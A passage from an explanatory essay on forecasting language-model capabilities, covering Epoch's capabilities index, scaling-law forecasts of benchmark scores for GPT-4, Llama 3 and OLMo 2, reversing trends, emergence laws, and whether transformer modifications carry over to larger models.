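The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the best-known attempt to track overall ability. Averaging raw scores works badly over several years, because old benchmarks become too easy and new models often skip them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a solution similar to the one used for school exams with different questions. A model ranks higher if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. In exam models of this type, the expected score is

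1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability of the model, b is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a is how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%. A computer estimates all these numbers together, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests. Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, a value of 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, a value of 150.

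The record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, according to Epoch AI. The record among other models rose by 6 points a year.

In Epoch's published values, a straight line through the six record-setting reasoning models up to GPT-5 rises by 14.0 points a year. As a simple test of the trend, the table extends that line to later records.

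| Model | Release | Value on the extended line | Epoch's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 152.6 | 150.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.2 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 157.3 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.4 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 160.2 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.0 | 162.5 |

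The largest miss is 2.3 points, or about two months of progress. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, two strong models from July 2026, set no record and were about two points below the line, but within Epoch's margins of error. These would have been very good forecasts for ten months ahead, but nobody made them at the time. Epoch also re-estimates old values as new scores come in. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, for example, lists Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, almost a point higher than the later table.

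A forecast made the same way a year earlier would have been too low. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates the pace before April 2024 at about 8 points a year. At that pace, the record would have risen from 130 in June 2024 to about 146 in June 2026. OpenAI's o3 passed that level in April 2025, and the actual record in June 2026 was 162.5. Reasoning models were better on many benchmarks at once, so the errors did not cancel out.

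Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines this break by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of the data and checking how well each predicts later models, mainly those of the next six months. On three of four measures of progress, two separate straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. The second line is useful for forecasting from 2026 onwards, but nobody could have drawn it before the first reasoning models existed.

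The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers had not trained them for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models intensively. An index with more weight on other kinds of work might have shown a smaller acceleration.

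*General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares the index to IQ and argues that the size of a point depends on the assumptions of the statistical model. A rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same gain in ability as a rise from 150 to 160, so a straight line on this scale doesn't prove that ability grows steadily. The index also can't settle the argument about GPT-3, because its values begin in December 2021, and Epoch advises caution with any from before 2023.

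### A benchmark that left the trend

Zhang and colleagues show that results can shift on one benchmark while remaining stable on others. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated a ceiling, the score that 98% of models with a given pretraining compute do not exceed. They fitted the ceilings to openly available models from one period and checked them against models from the following three months. On four benchmarks, the share of new models under the ceiling was within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

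This test is less demanding than it sounds. The new models used compute within the range the earlier ones had covered, and a ceiling that ignored compute was off by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve.

On difficult competition mathematics, though, the ceiling kept rising. For a model with 13 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues estimate that it rose from 3% for the earliest models in their data to 94% for the latest, which came out in early 2026. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, it rose from 15% to 52%. They tested the newer and older models with the same procedure, so a more favorable test setup doesn't explain the increase. A forecast based on the old relation between size and score would have been far too low for mathematics.

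Amodei describes his own forecasts in similar terms. In a 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked him what had changed most since their conversation three years earlier. Amodei said the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a college student, and then to the beginnings of professional work. But he doubted he would have predicted "the specific direction of code", where models had gone further. He had also named programming when Midha asked him about GPT-3.

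His claim about the overall trend is hard to check, because "smart college student" is not a measurement and he gave no earlier forecast to compare it with. He also told Patel that when he first saw scaling work in 2019, he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that it would keep producing gains, which makes it less impressive that progress turned out "roughly" as he expected.

### What a forecast of the average leaves out

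A forecast can get the average right and still miss the ability that matters most. If one of 25 benchmarks jumps from 5% to 80% and the others do exactly as expected, the average would be at most 3 points above the forecast, which is no more than the ordinary error in the example at the start. If that benchmark measured how much the model helps with a dangerous task, the jump would be the most important result of the training run.

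Finnveden answered that most of a model's economic value comes from doing well on a wide range of tasks, and he thought scaling alone had become less likely to produce a big surprise on these. He accepted that scaling could still surprise people if the tasks that transform the economy turn out to be as narrow as arithmetic. His answer is useful to a company estimating future sales, but it does little to reassure someone worried about one particular misuse.

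A developer also can't learn much about a given training run from a trend over time. The line on Epoch's index passes through record-setting models, each the best that any company had released by that date. In April 2026, the French developer Mistral released Mistral Medium 3.5 five days after the release of GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI gives Mistral's model a value of 142.5, 19 points below GPT-5.5 Pro. Mistral could not have predicted its own model's value from even a perfect forecast of the record.

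Even a company that usually sets the record can't use the trend in performance over time to choose between two plans for its next model. The trend combines the effects of higher spending, better data and new training methods, and it continues only as long as companies keep spending more and improving their data and methods. To know what ten times the compute would add, a developer has to vary the compute while holding everything else fixed, which is usually affordable only with small models.

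## Forecasting a benchmark score from small training runs

To forecast what a planned model will score on a benchmark, a developer usually trains a series of much smaller models on the same data, measures how they improve, and extends the trend. Extending the trend in scores directly often fails, because the small models may all score close to chance. Their loss on the correct answers can keep falling even then, which is why many developers forecast the loss first and then convert it into a score.

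### From compute to loss to score

The developer first fits a scaling law to the small models' losses and uses it to predict the large model's loss. This is normally the task loss, which is the loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions, rather than the loss on ordinary text. The developer then plots the small models' scores against their task losses and fits an S-shaped curve, which runs from the score expected from guessing up to about 100%. The forecast is the score on this curve at the large model's predicted loss.

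Here is an invented example. A benchmark has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%, and the curve from the second step is

score = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(20(L − L0)))

L is the task loss, and L0 is the loss at which the score is halfway between guessing and perfect, here 1.00. Three small models, trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, reach task losses of 1.30, 1.20 and 1.12. If the floor is 0.79, the avoidable parts are 0.51, 0.41 and 0.33, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the avoidable part by about 0.8. Two more tenfold increases, to 10,000 units, should reduce it to 0.21. The model would then have a loss of 0.79 + 0.21 = 1.00 and a score of 62.5%, although the best of the small models scored only 31%.

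The method can therefore forecast a jump, but a small error in the predicted loss can cause a large error in the predicted score. If the large model's loss turns out to be 1.02, the loss forecast was off by only 2%, about as much as the January 2020 forecast of GPT-3's loss. But the model then scores 55%, about 7 points below the forecast. Errors in the loss affect the score most near L0, where the curve is steepest. At a loss of 0.80, where the model scores almost 99%, the same error of 0.02 changes the score by less than a point.

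The second step can also go wrong because the small models all fall on the flat lower part of the curve. The table compares the curve above with one that has a steepness of 16 instead of 20 and an L0 of 0.97.

| Compute (units) | Task loss | Score on the first curve | Score on the second curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (small run) | 1.30 | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| 10 (small run) | 1.20 | 26.3% | 26.8% |
| 100 (small run) | 1.12 | 31.2% | 31.2% |
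| 10,000 (forecast) | 1.00 | 62.5% | 53.7% |

On the small runs, the curves differ by at most half a point. A benchmark with 1,000 questions could not distinguish them, because its scores typically vary by more than a point depending on which questions it happens to contain. At the large model's loss, the curves are 9 points apart. A developer with some larger models from an earlier project can use their scores to fill in the upper part of the curve.

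### The forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

The best-known forecasts of this kind are those OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023. To predict GPT-4's loss, OpenAI fitted a scaling law with a floor to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI reports that the forecast was highly accurate and shows this on a graph, but does not give a numerical error.

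For HumanEval, the benchmark of short programming problems, OpenAI went straight from compute to the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. It used the formula

average of −log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where C is the compute and α and k are constants to fit. The formula that Hu and colleagues later used for success rates has the same form. It assumes that a good enough model could drive the loss on the answer all the way to zero, and that the loss on every token falls at the same rate.

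OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It fitted the formula to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered its predictions before GPT-4 had finished training. It published the graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very close. It says the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

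This is strong evidence that developers can forecast some scores from much smaller training runs, but the forecast covered only an average of logarithms on a selected set of problems. Averaging logarithms gives a lot of weight to problems the model rarely solves. If a model solves one problem in 90% of its attempts and another in 10%, its ordinary average is 50%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to 30%. GPT-4's commonly quoted HumanEval score, 67%, is an ordinary average, and OpenAI published no forecast of it. OpenAI also used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once, given enough attempts. This excludes problems that the small models never solve, where a new ability would be hardest to foresee.

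Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a two-step forecast of benchmark scores for a model with 405 billion parameters. Meta first trained models with between 40 million and 16 billion parameters, using up to 10^22 FLOP per run. The large model used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times as much as the largest of these runs. Meta also used the small runs to help choose the large model's size, estimating from them that it should have 402 billion parameters.

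The benchmark was ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. In the first step, Meta fitted a straight line relating training compute to the loss on the correct answers. In the second, it fitted the S-curve to the small models and models from its earlier Llama 2 family. The largest Llama 2 model had used about a fiftieth of the new model's compute, so these data points extended much closer to the target than the small runs did. Meta reports that the forecast was only slightly too low.

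Using Llama 2 was risky because Meta had trained those models on different data and split their text into tokens differently. According to Lourie and colleagues, Mayilvahanan and others showed in 2025 that models with the same pretraining loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size or architecture, as long as the training data stays the same. Meta's forecast worked even though the data had changed.

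The benchmark may have made the forecast easier. After post-training, the large model scored 96.9% on ARC-Challenge, and even the 8-billion-parameter version scored 83.4%. The forecast therefore probably fell near the flat top of the S-curve, where errors in the loss have little effect on the predicted score. Meta shows a forecast for only this benchmark and does not say whether it recorded the prediction before the run.

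### The OLMo model ladder

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) give a fuller account of successes and failures in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They forecast the scores of two models from the openly released OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion.

Their "ladder" consisted of 16 small models, in four sizes between 190 million and 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on four different amounts of text. Training all 16 took less than 1% of the compute used for the two target models combined. The larger target used about 200 times as much compute as the biggest run on the ladder, and the smaller target about 80 times.

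In the first step, Bhagia and colleagues fitted a formula with a floor and separate terms for the number of parameters and the number of tokens. In the second, they fitted an S-curve to about 1,400 points, which they collected by testing each small model many times during training as well as at the end. They also added an artificial point with a loss of zero and a score of 100% to prevent large errors in the curve where they had no data.

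The table gives each error as a percentage of the actual score, so forecasting 45% for a model that scores 50% counts as a 10% error.

| Benchmark | Error, 7 billion parameters | Error, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a scene continues) | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 2.0% | 2.7% |
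| CommonsenseQA (common-sense questions) | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 9.4% | 11.4% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 10.6% | 7.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 16.9% | 17.5% |

Bhagia and colleagues' forecasts missed by an average of 3.8 points for the smaller target model and 4.2 for the larger. Their worst forecast was on ARC-Challenge, the benchmark Meta reported forecasting accurately. They had predicted too high a task loss, and so too low a score. Even if one developer can forecast a benchmark score with a two-step method, another may not be able to.

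Before training the large model, a developer can use the small ones to get some warning of which forecasts will fail. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the loss on each benchmark fluctuated across the last ten saved versions of the biggest ladder model. Benchmarks with larger fluctuations tended to have larger errors in the second step, with a correlation of 0.82 for the smaller target. Some of the fluctuation comes from short tests; OpenBookQA, for example, has only 500 questions.

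The main results exclude two other benchmarks, BoolQ and Winogrande, because both were noisy. For BoolQ, the forecast of the smaller target's score was only 1.8% off even though the forecast of its loss was 11.4% off, so an accurate score forecast doesn't prove that both steps worked.

Bhagia and colleagues also tried replacing the task loss with the loss on ordinary web text. For the smaller target, this cut the error on ARC-Challenge from 16.9% to 1.4% but raised the error on HellaSwag from 1.4% to 4.5%. Choosing the better loss for each benchmark after seeing the results would make the method look more accurate than it is. Bhagia and colleagues generally recommend the task loss because they expect it to work on a wider range of tasks.

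The MMLU forecast, accurate to about 1%, is for an easier version of the test than the usual one. The researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to the text of each option and took the most probable as its answer. In the usual version, the prompt lists all four options and the model has to answer with a letter. Models can't do this until they have several billion parameters, so the ladder provides little to extrapolate from. Bhagia and colleagues also used the ladder to forecast scores for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and report larger errors.

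### Going straight from compute to the score

If errors in the loss become larger errors in the score, it may be better to skip the loss. Apple researchers tested this in December 2025 in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They first rescaled each score so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1, then fitted

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is the rescaled score, C is the compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. Suppose a model scores 0.10, and ten times the compute multiplies −log Q by 0.6. Each further tenfold increase then brings the score to 0.25, 0.44, 0.61 and 0.74. The improvement speeds up at first and slows down later, so one formula can describe the whole S-shape.

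They fitted the formula on runs with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Over 12 benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 points. The error was smallest on SciQ, a set of science questions, at 0.5 points, and largest on the math word problems of GSM8K, at 5.6 points. In a comparison of methods, the direct formula's average error was 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points. They think this is because errors from the first step grow in the second.

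Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they predicted scores directly from the numbers of parameters and tokens, they missed by more than 30 points on average. The two studies used different formulas, and the OLMo forecasts extrapolated much further. The Apple researchers also left out runs that scored close to guessing, where predicting the loss first should help most. The direct method probably works better when small models can already do the task and the forecast does not extrapolate far.

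Both methods depend on the training data. When the Apple researchers trained models only on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages, the formula still fit scores on general question-answering well, but the models did no better than guessing on mathematics and programming. So a scaling law fitted to one mixture of data can't be used to predict scores for another.

The effect of adding data can also depend on the size of the model. Near the end of pretraining, Meta added training problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark. This improved the 8-billion-parameter model's performance by 24% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, but made almost no difference to the 405-billion-parameter model. A forecast based on the smaller model alone would have overestimated the benefit to the larger one.

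### Forecasts from an unfinished run

Once the large run has started, developers can forecast from its own early results instead of from small models. Patel and colleagues tested this in 2026 on OLMo-3-7B, a later model in the OLMo family. They used only the first 80,000 of its 1.4 million training steps to forecast its final scores on ten benchmarks. For each benchmark, they chose whichever of their smooth scores best predicted results in the later part of those 80,000 steps.

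Patel and colleagues' forecasts missed by 2.4 points on average, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from the loss on web text and 5.5 for one from compute. On HellaSwag, their error was 0.3 points, while the other two forecasts were off by 9 or more. But on OpenBookQA they missed by 6.9 points, while the forecast from compute was almost exactly right. These results come from one run of one model, and Patel and colleagues did not test whether their curves hold from one model size to another.

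Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, train a small network to predict whether a large model will answer a question correctly, based on the model's internal activity while it processes the question. A network trained early in the large model's training run still works on later versions of the model, and it cuts the time needed for a test from about an hour to three minutes. However, predicting a later version's score requires that version's internal activity, so the method makes testing faster but does not forecast what more training will achieve.

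The table compares the forecasts described so far. The second column shows the target's compute divided by that of the largest run in the fit. In the last row, the divisor is the compute used in the part of the run already completed.

| Forecast | Extrapolation in compute | Error | Registered before the run ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, loss on code | at least 10,000 times | no figure given | made early in the run, without its results |
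| GPT-4, HumanEval in six groups | at least 1,000 times | no figure given; worst on the easiest group | yes |
| Llama 3, ARC-Challenge | 3,800 times | slightly too low; no figure given | not reported |
| OLMo 2, eight benchmarks | about 80 and 200 times | 3.8 and 4.2 points on average | not reported |
| Apple's direct formula, 12 benchmarks | up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points on average | no |
| Patel and colleagues, ten benchmarks | about 18 times | 2.4 points on average | no |

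The forecasts that extrapolate furthest come from companies that published only a selection of their results and did not state the size of their errors. The academic and Apple studies report their errors for every benchmark, but they extrapolate less far and mostly test predictions on runs that had already finished. No forecast of a benchmark score in the table combines a long extrapolation, a stated error and registration in advance, although Marin's forecast of its largest model's loss did.

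A developer choosing between two plans may only need to know which will do better, not its exact score. Patel and colleagues tested this with 25 collections of training text, using models with as few as 4 million parameters to predict which collections would produce the best billion-parameter model. Ranking the collections by the small models' best smooth score put more than 85% of pairs in the right order, with about a hundred-thousandth of the large model's compute. Ranking by the small models' benchmark scores took about 10,000 times more compute to work as well.

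### Benchmarks that do not follow the loss

The studies above mostly use benchmarks on which scores rise as models grow. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined existing data to find out how common this pattern is. A linear scaling law fitted closely in only 39% of cases, meaning that the score, mathematically transformed if necessary, followed a nearly straight line when plotted against pretraining loss.

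The 39% figure describes the shape of the trends, not how many forecasts succeeded. Some of the other 61% may follow a curve that a more flexible formula could fit, and a straight line that fits existing results can still mispredict the next model's score. Later papers state the finding more strongly. Lourie and colleagues themselves wrote in 2026 that as little as 39% of tasks "scale reliably", and Patel and colleagues cite the 2025 paper as showing that most such fits fail to extrapolate reliably.

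The 2025 paper also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment can completely change the trend. The contrasting results on ARC-Challenge may be an example. This sensitivity is a more serious problem for forecasters than the 39% figure, because they can't just look up which benchmarks are predictable.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue that scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict because of the probabilities that models give to the wrong options. The task loss depends only on the probability of the right answer, but whether the model answers correctly also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options.

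Suppose a small model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 2%, the most likely wrong option 1%, and the rest to text that is not among the options. It answers correctly because the right answer is the most likely option. A larger model gives the right answer 10% and the wrong option 12%. The loss on the right answer is lower, at 2.30 instead of 3.91, but the larger model gets the question wrong. If right and wrong options gain probability at different rates on different questions, the score can change irregularly even while the task loss falls smoothly.

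The obvious remedy is to include the wrong options in the loss. This makes the loss reflect the score more fully, but it helps little if the loss becomes harder to extrapolate. When Bhagia and colleagues tried it on the OLMo ladder, the prediction error for the smaller target model fell from 10.6% to 7.1% on OpenBookQA but rose from 1.3% to 18.3% on MMLU.

### Trends that reverse

An S-curve can only rise as the loss falls, so it can't describe a task on which larger models do worse. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, collected several such tasks. One was Hindsight Neglect, a set of questions about whether somebody was right to take a bet. For example, a man pays 5 dollars for a one-in-ten chance of winning 20 dollars, and happens to win. The bet was bad because that chance is worth only 2 dollars on average, but a model that bases its answer on the outcome will get the question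 wrong.

On this task, OpenAI found that accuracy fell as its earlier models got larger, but that GPT-4 reversed the trend. A forecaster extrapolating from the smaller models would have expected GPT-4 to do worse than all of them. OpenAI's report, which also describes its successful forecasts for HumanEval, gives this as its example of a capability that is still hard to predict. Jason Wei and others had recently reported similar reversals, which researchers call U-shaped scaling because the score falls and then rises.

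One plausible explanation is that a task can have a misleading shortcut. The smallest models can't use the shortcut, so they guess. Medium-sized models learn it and do worse than guessing, and only the largest learn to reason about the odds. If this is right, a falling score may mean that models have learned part of the task, but the developer can't tell from it at what size scores will start to improve, or whether they will.

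OpenAI notes that performance on an individual HumanEval problem sometimes worsens with scale, even though its formula described groups of problems well. A developer can therefore forecast the pass rate for a group correctly and still be wrong about whether the new model will solve a particular problem that an older one could.

### Fine-tuning small models to find a threshold

All these methods work poorly when every small model scores at chance. Du and colleagues, for example, could not have found their threshold, a pretraining loss of about 2.2, from the scores of their smaller models. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) proposes a way to find such a threshold without training a model that has crossed it.

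They fine-tune small models, which means training them further on examples of the task. After fine-tuning, weaker models begin to beat guessing, so the threshold moves to a higher loss. The more examples the models get, the further it moves. Snell and colleagues repeat this with different amounts of data, find the threshold each time, and fit what they call an emergence law:

E = k · log(D)^α + C

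E is the threshold, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants to fit. Setting D to the small number of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt then gives an estimate, with a range of uncertainty, of the loss at which a model will be able to do the task from the prompt alone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best small model has a loss of 2.35. Models fine-tuned on 5,000 examples begin to improve at a threshold loss of 2.53, and models fine-tuned on 500 begin at 2.41. If α is 1, every tenfold cut in the number of examples lowers the threshold by 0.12, so with five examples it should be about 2.17. The developer can then use an ordinary scaling law to calculate how much compute it takes to reach that loss.

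The last step of this calculation is the least certain, because the developer has to extend the curve from hundreds of examples down to five, and a different value of α would give a different threshold. The method also forecasts only a modest distance ahead. Snell and colleagues report that in some cases they could correctly predict whether models with up to four times as much compute would have gained the ability. GPT-3 used about 13 times the compute of the next smaller model in its family, so a forecast from that model would have had to cover an increase more than three times as large.

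The method also requires the developer to name the task and collect training examples for it. OpenAI might have used it to study three-digit addition, for which a computer can generate unlimited examples. But it would not have revealed that GPT-3 could write Python unless somebody had thought to test for programming.

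## Predicting what a change of architecture will do

The forecasts for GPT-4, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 used small models to predict a larger one of much the same design. GPT-3 suited this method too, because OpenAI had built it as a much larger GPT-2 with only minor changes to the architecture. Kaplan and colleagues had also found that deep, narrow transformers reach almost the same loss as shallow, wide ones of equal size. A developer who changes how the layers work has less to rely on, because nobody has yet fitted a curve of loss against compute for the new design. Its loss may fall faster or slower with compute than the old design's.

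### How a worse design can become the better one

In an invented example, the losses of two designs approach the same floor as compute grows. With C units of compute, the loss above that floor is 2.0C^(−0.10) for the old design and 2.6C^(−0.12) for the new one. The new design starts 30% worse but gains almost 5% on the old one with every tenfold increase in compute. It catches up when C^0.02 = 1.3, which happens at C = 1.3^50, or about 500,000 units.

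| Compute (units) | Avoidable loss, old design | Avoidable loss, new design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.60 |
| 100 | 1.26 | 1.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 500,000 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

A developer who compared the designs at 10,000 units of compute would reject the one that performs better at 100 million. Fitting a curve to each design's losses would show that the curves cross, but would not reliably show where. If the developer estimated the new design's exponent as 0.115 instead of 0.120, the predicted crossing would move to 39 million units, and an estimate of 0.125 would move it to 36,000. At 100 units, an error of 0.005 in the exponent changes the loss by only about 0.03, and slight mistuning could easily change a model's loss by that much.

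Real architectures do change rank as models get larger. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compares about 100 models of ten architectures, with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. The researchers trained all of them to fill in missing stretches of the same web text, then fine-tuned them on language tasks. One architecture, the Evolved Transformer, was found by an automated search and combines attention with convolutions, which mix each token with its neighbours. The table gives scores on the SuperGLUE language tasks.

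| Size | Ordinary transformer | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny (under 20 million parameters) | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small (60–79 million) | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base (about 220 million) | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large (0.7–1.0 billion) | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL (2.2–2.9 billion) | 81.5 | 78.3 |

The lead at the smallest size is too slight to mean much, but the deficits of more than 3 points at two of the larger sizes are less likely to be due to chance. Someone who had tested only the two smallest pairs would have had no reason to expect those deficits.

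Other designs improved less as they grew. The Performer replaces attention with an approximation whose compute grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Between the base and large sizes, its loss fell from 2.23 to 2.16, while the ordinary transformer's fell from 1.75 to 1.61. Of the ten designs, the ordinary transformer gained the most from extra compute, although it was not the best at every size. Tay and colleagues advise caution before committing an expensive training run to a design that drastically changes the attention mechanism.

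### Most published improvements do not carry over

A developer may not avoid this problem by adopting changes that other researchers have already shown to work. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of published changes to the transformer in one codebase and compared each with an ordinary transformer of 223 million parameters. Most gave no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped were minor, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in that same codebase. To check for mistakes, the researchers asked the inventors of 12 of the changes to review the new versions. The six who replied all confirmed that the versions were correct.

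The researchers had kept the hyperparameters fixed, which may have put some designs at a disadvantage. They therefore tried 25 other configurations of one such design, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. In the first attempt, its loss partway through training was 2.40, compared with 2.18 for the ordinary transformer. Only two of the other configurations did better than 2.40, and the best reached 2.27. This shows that tuning can improve a design considerably without matching the ordinary transformer, although it is evidence about only one design.

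Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at the Chinese technology company Tencent with newer changes and larger models. They trained a baseline and 19 modified versions, each with 1.2 billion parameters, on the same 23 billion tokens, and averaged the scores over 12 benchmarks. Three baseline runs with different random seeds typically varied by 0.2 points. The researchers used a stricter significance threshold than the usual 5%, because at 5%, 19 comparisons would have a 62% chance of producing at least one false success if none of the changes had any effect. Two changes passed the stricter threshold, with gains of 0.9 and 0.7 points, and five made the model significantly worse.

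They then trained some of the designs with 3 billion parameters. All three attempts to train HybridNorm, one of the two successes, broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. The other success, Softpick, still beat the baseline but fell from first place to sixth, while a combination that had been seventh came first. All seven promising changes that finished training at this size beat the baseline, so the smaller test seems to have predicted the direction of each effect but not which change would help most. Even the agreement on direction is less certain than it looks, because there was only one baseline run at this size. If its seed was unlucky, all seven changes would look better than they are.

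The researchers used one set of hyperparameters throughout, so HybridNorm might have succeeded with better tuning. But a developer planning a large run would also have to ask whether better tuning would help, and an answer at 1.2 billion parameters would not have settled the question at 3 billion.

### A change that worked without an explanation

One of the changes that did carry over had no theory behind it. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020), published in February 2020, three months before OpenAI announced GPT-3, modified the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between the attention layers. An ordinary feed-forward layer multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters, sets the negative results to zero and multiplies by a second matrix. Shazeer's version computes two sets of numbers from the input and multiplies them together, so that one set acts as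 a gate on the other. This needs a third matrix, so he made the layer a third narrower to keep the number of parameters and the amount of computation the same.

The best gated version lowered the loss from 1.677 to 1.633, and several versions improved the scores on most language tasks. Shazeer offered no explanation, joking that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". He had measured the benefit but had no theory from which anyone could have predicted it. Fedus and colleagues confirmed the gain a year later, although Shazeer was one of them and they used much the same software. Most openly released language models now have gated layers.

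Lyu, Xu and colleagues offer an explanation six years later in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). They start from a matrix that records, for each pair of training examples, how much learning from one changes the model's output on the other. The matrix's condition number, κ, is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. When κ is large, the model learns some patterns much faster than others. In the worst case, each training step only multiplies the training loss by 1 − 1/κ. If κ is 100, cutting the loss to a tenth can take about 230 steps, and if κ is 10, it takes at most 22.

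For n training examples of d numbers each, Lyu and colleagues calculate that κ grows in proportion to n/d without gates and n/d² with them. In experiments, gated models mainly reduced training loss faster than ungated ones, and did not generalize noticeably better at the same training loss. The loss curves of gated and ungated models can cross during training, so a comparison that stops too early may favour the wrong design.

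The calculation applies to networks with two layers, random inputs and parameters that barely change during training, conditions far from those of a real language model. It suggests the direction of the effect, but Shazeer could not have used it to predict that his loss would fall by 0.044. Still, if the explanation is correct, a developer could calculate whether some other new layer should speed up training before testing it.

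### Whether equal loss means equal ability

Forecasting a new design's abilities would be much easier if any two models with the same loss had the same abilities. The developer would then need to forecast only the new design's loss, and could use the old design's curve to convert that loss to a score.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, report something close to this. They compared transformers with Mamba, a design that replaces attention with a running summary of the text. They trained their own models of about 420 million parameters, added published ones, and measured more than 6,000 saved versions. For each version they compared the loss on general text, L, with the loss on the correct answers to nine benchmarks, which they related by the formula

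answer loss = K(L − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the floors of the two losses, and K and κ (which is not the condition number here) are constants to fit. The curve moved substantially when the researchers changed the training text, but hardly moved when they kept the text and switched between a transformer and Mamba. Changing the model size, context length or optimizer settings also had little or no effect. They conclude that developers should choose training text for its effect on abilities, and can choose an architecture for its efficiency.

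The result is narrower than "equal ability" suggests. The researchers measured the loss on the right answers, and a model can improve on that measure without answering more questions correctly. On ARC-Challenge, Mamba followed the curve closely even though it never did better than guessing. Their main comparison also averages over benchmarks of common sense, school science and exam knowledge, none of which requires a model to find or repeat a detail from a long text.

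Earlier results from Tay and colleagues conflict with the general claim. All the models in the next table were trained on the same text and reached almost the same loss. The Funnel Transformer shortens the text as it passes through the layers. The part of the MLP-Mixer that reads the input combines tokens using fixed weights instead of weights that depend on the text.

| Design | Parameters | Loss | SuperGLUE score |
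|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 738 million | 1.61 | 78.3 |
| Evolved Transformer | 1.0 billion | 1.62 | 77.1 |
| Funnel Transformer | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 68.0 |
| MLP-Mixer | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 58.9 |

Tay and colleagues fine-tuned the models before testing them, so the gaps may partly reflect how well each design learns from fine-tuning. They note that SuperGLUE tasks generally require comparing different parts of the input, which convolutional designs are not equipped to do.

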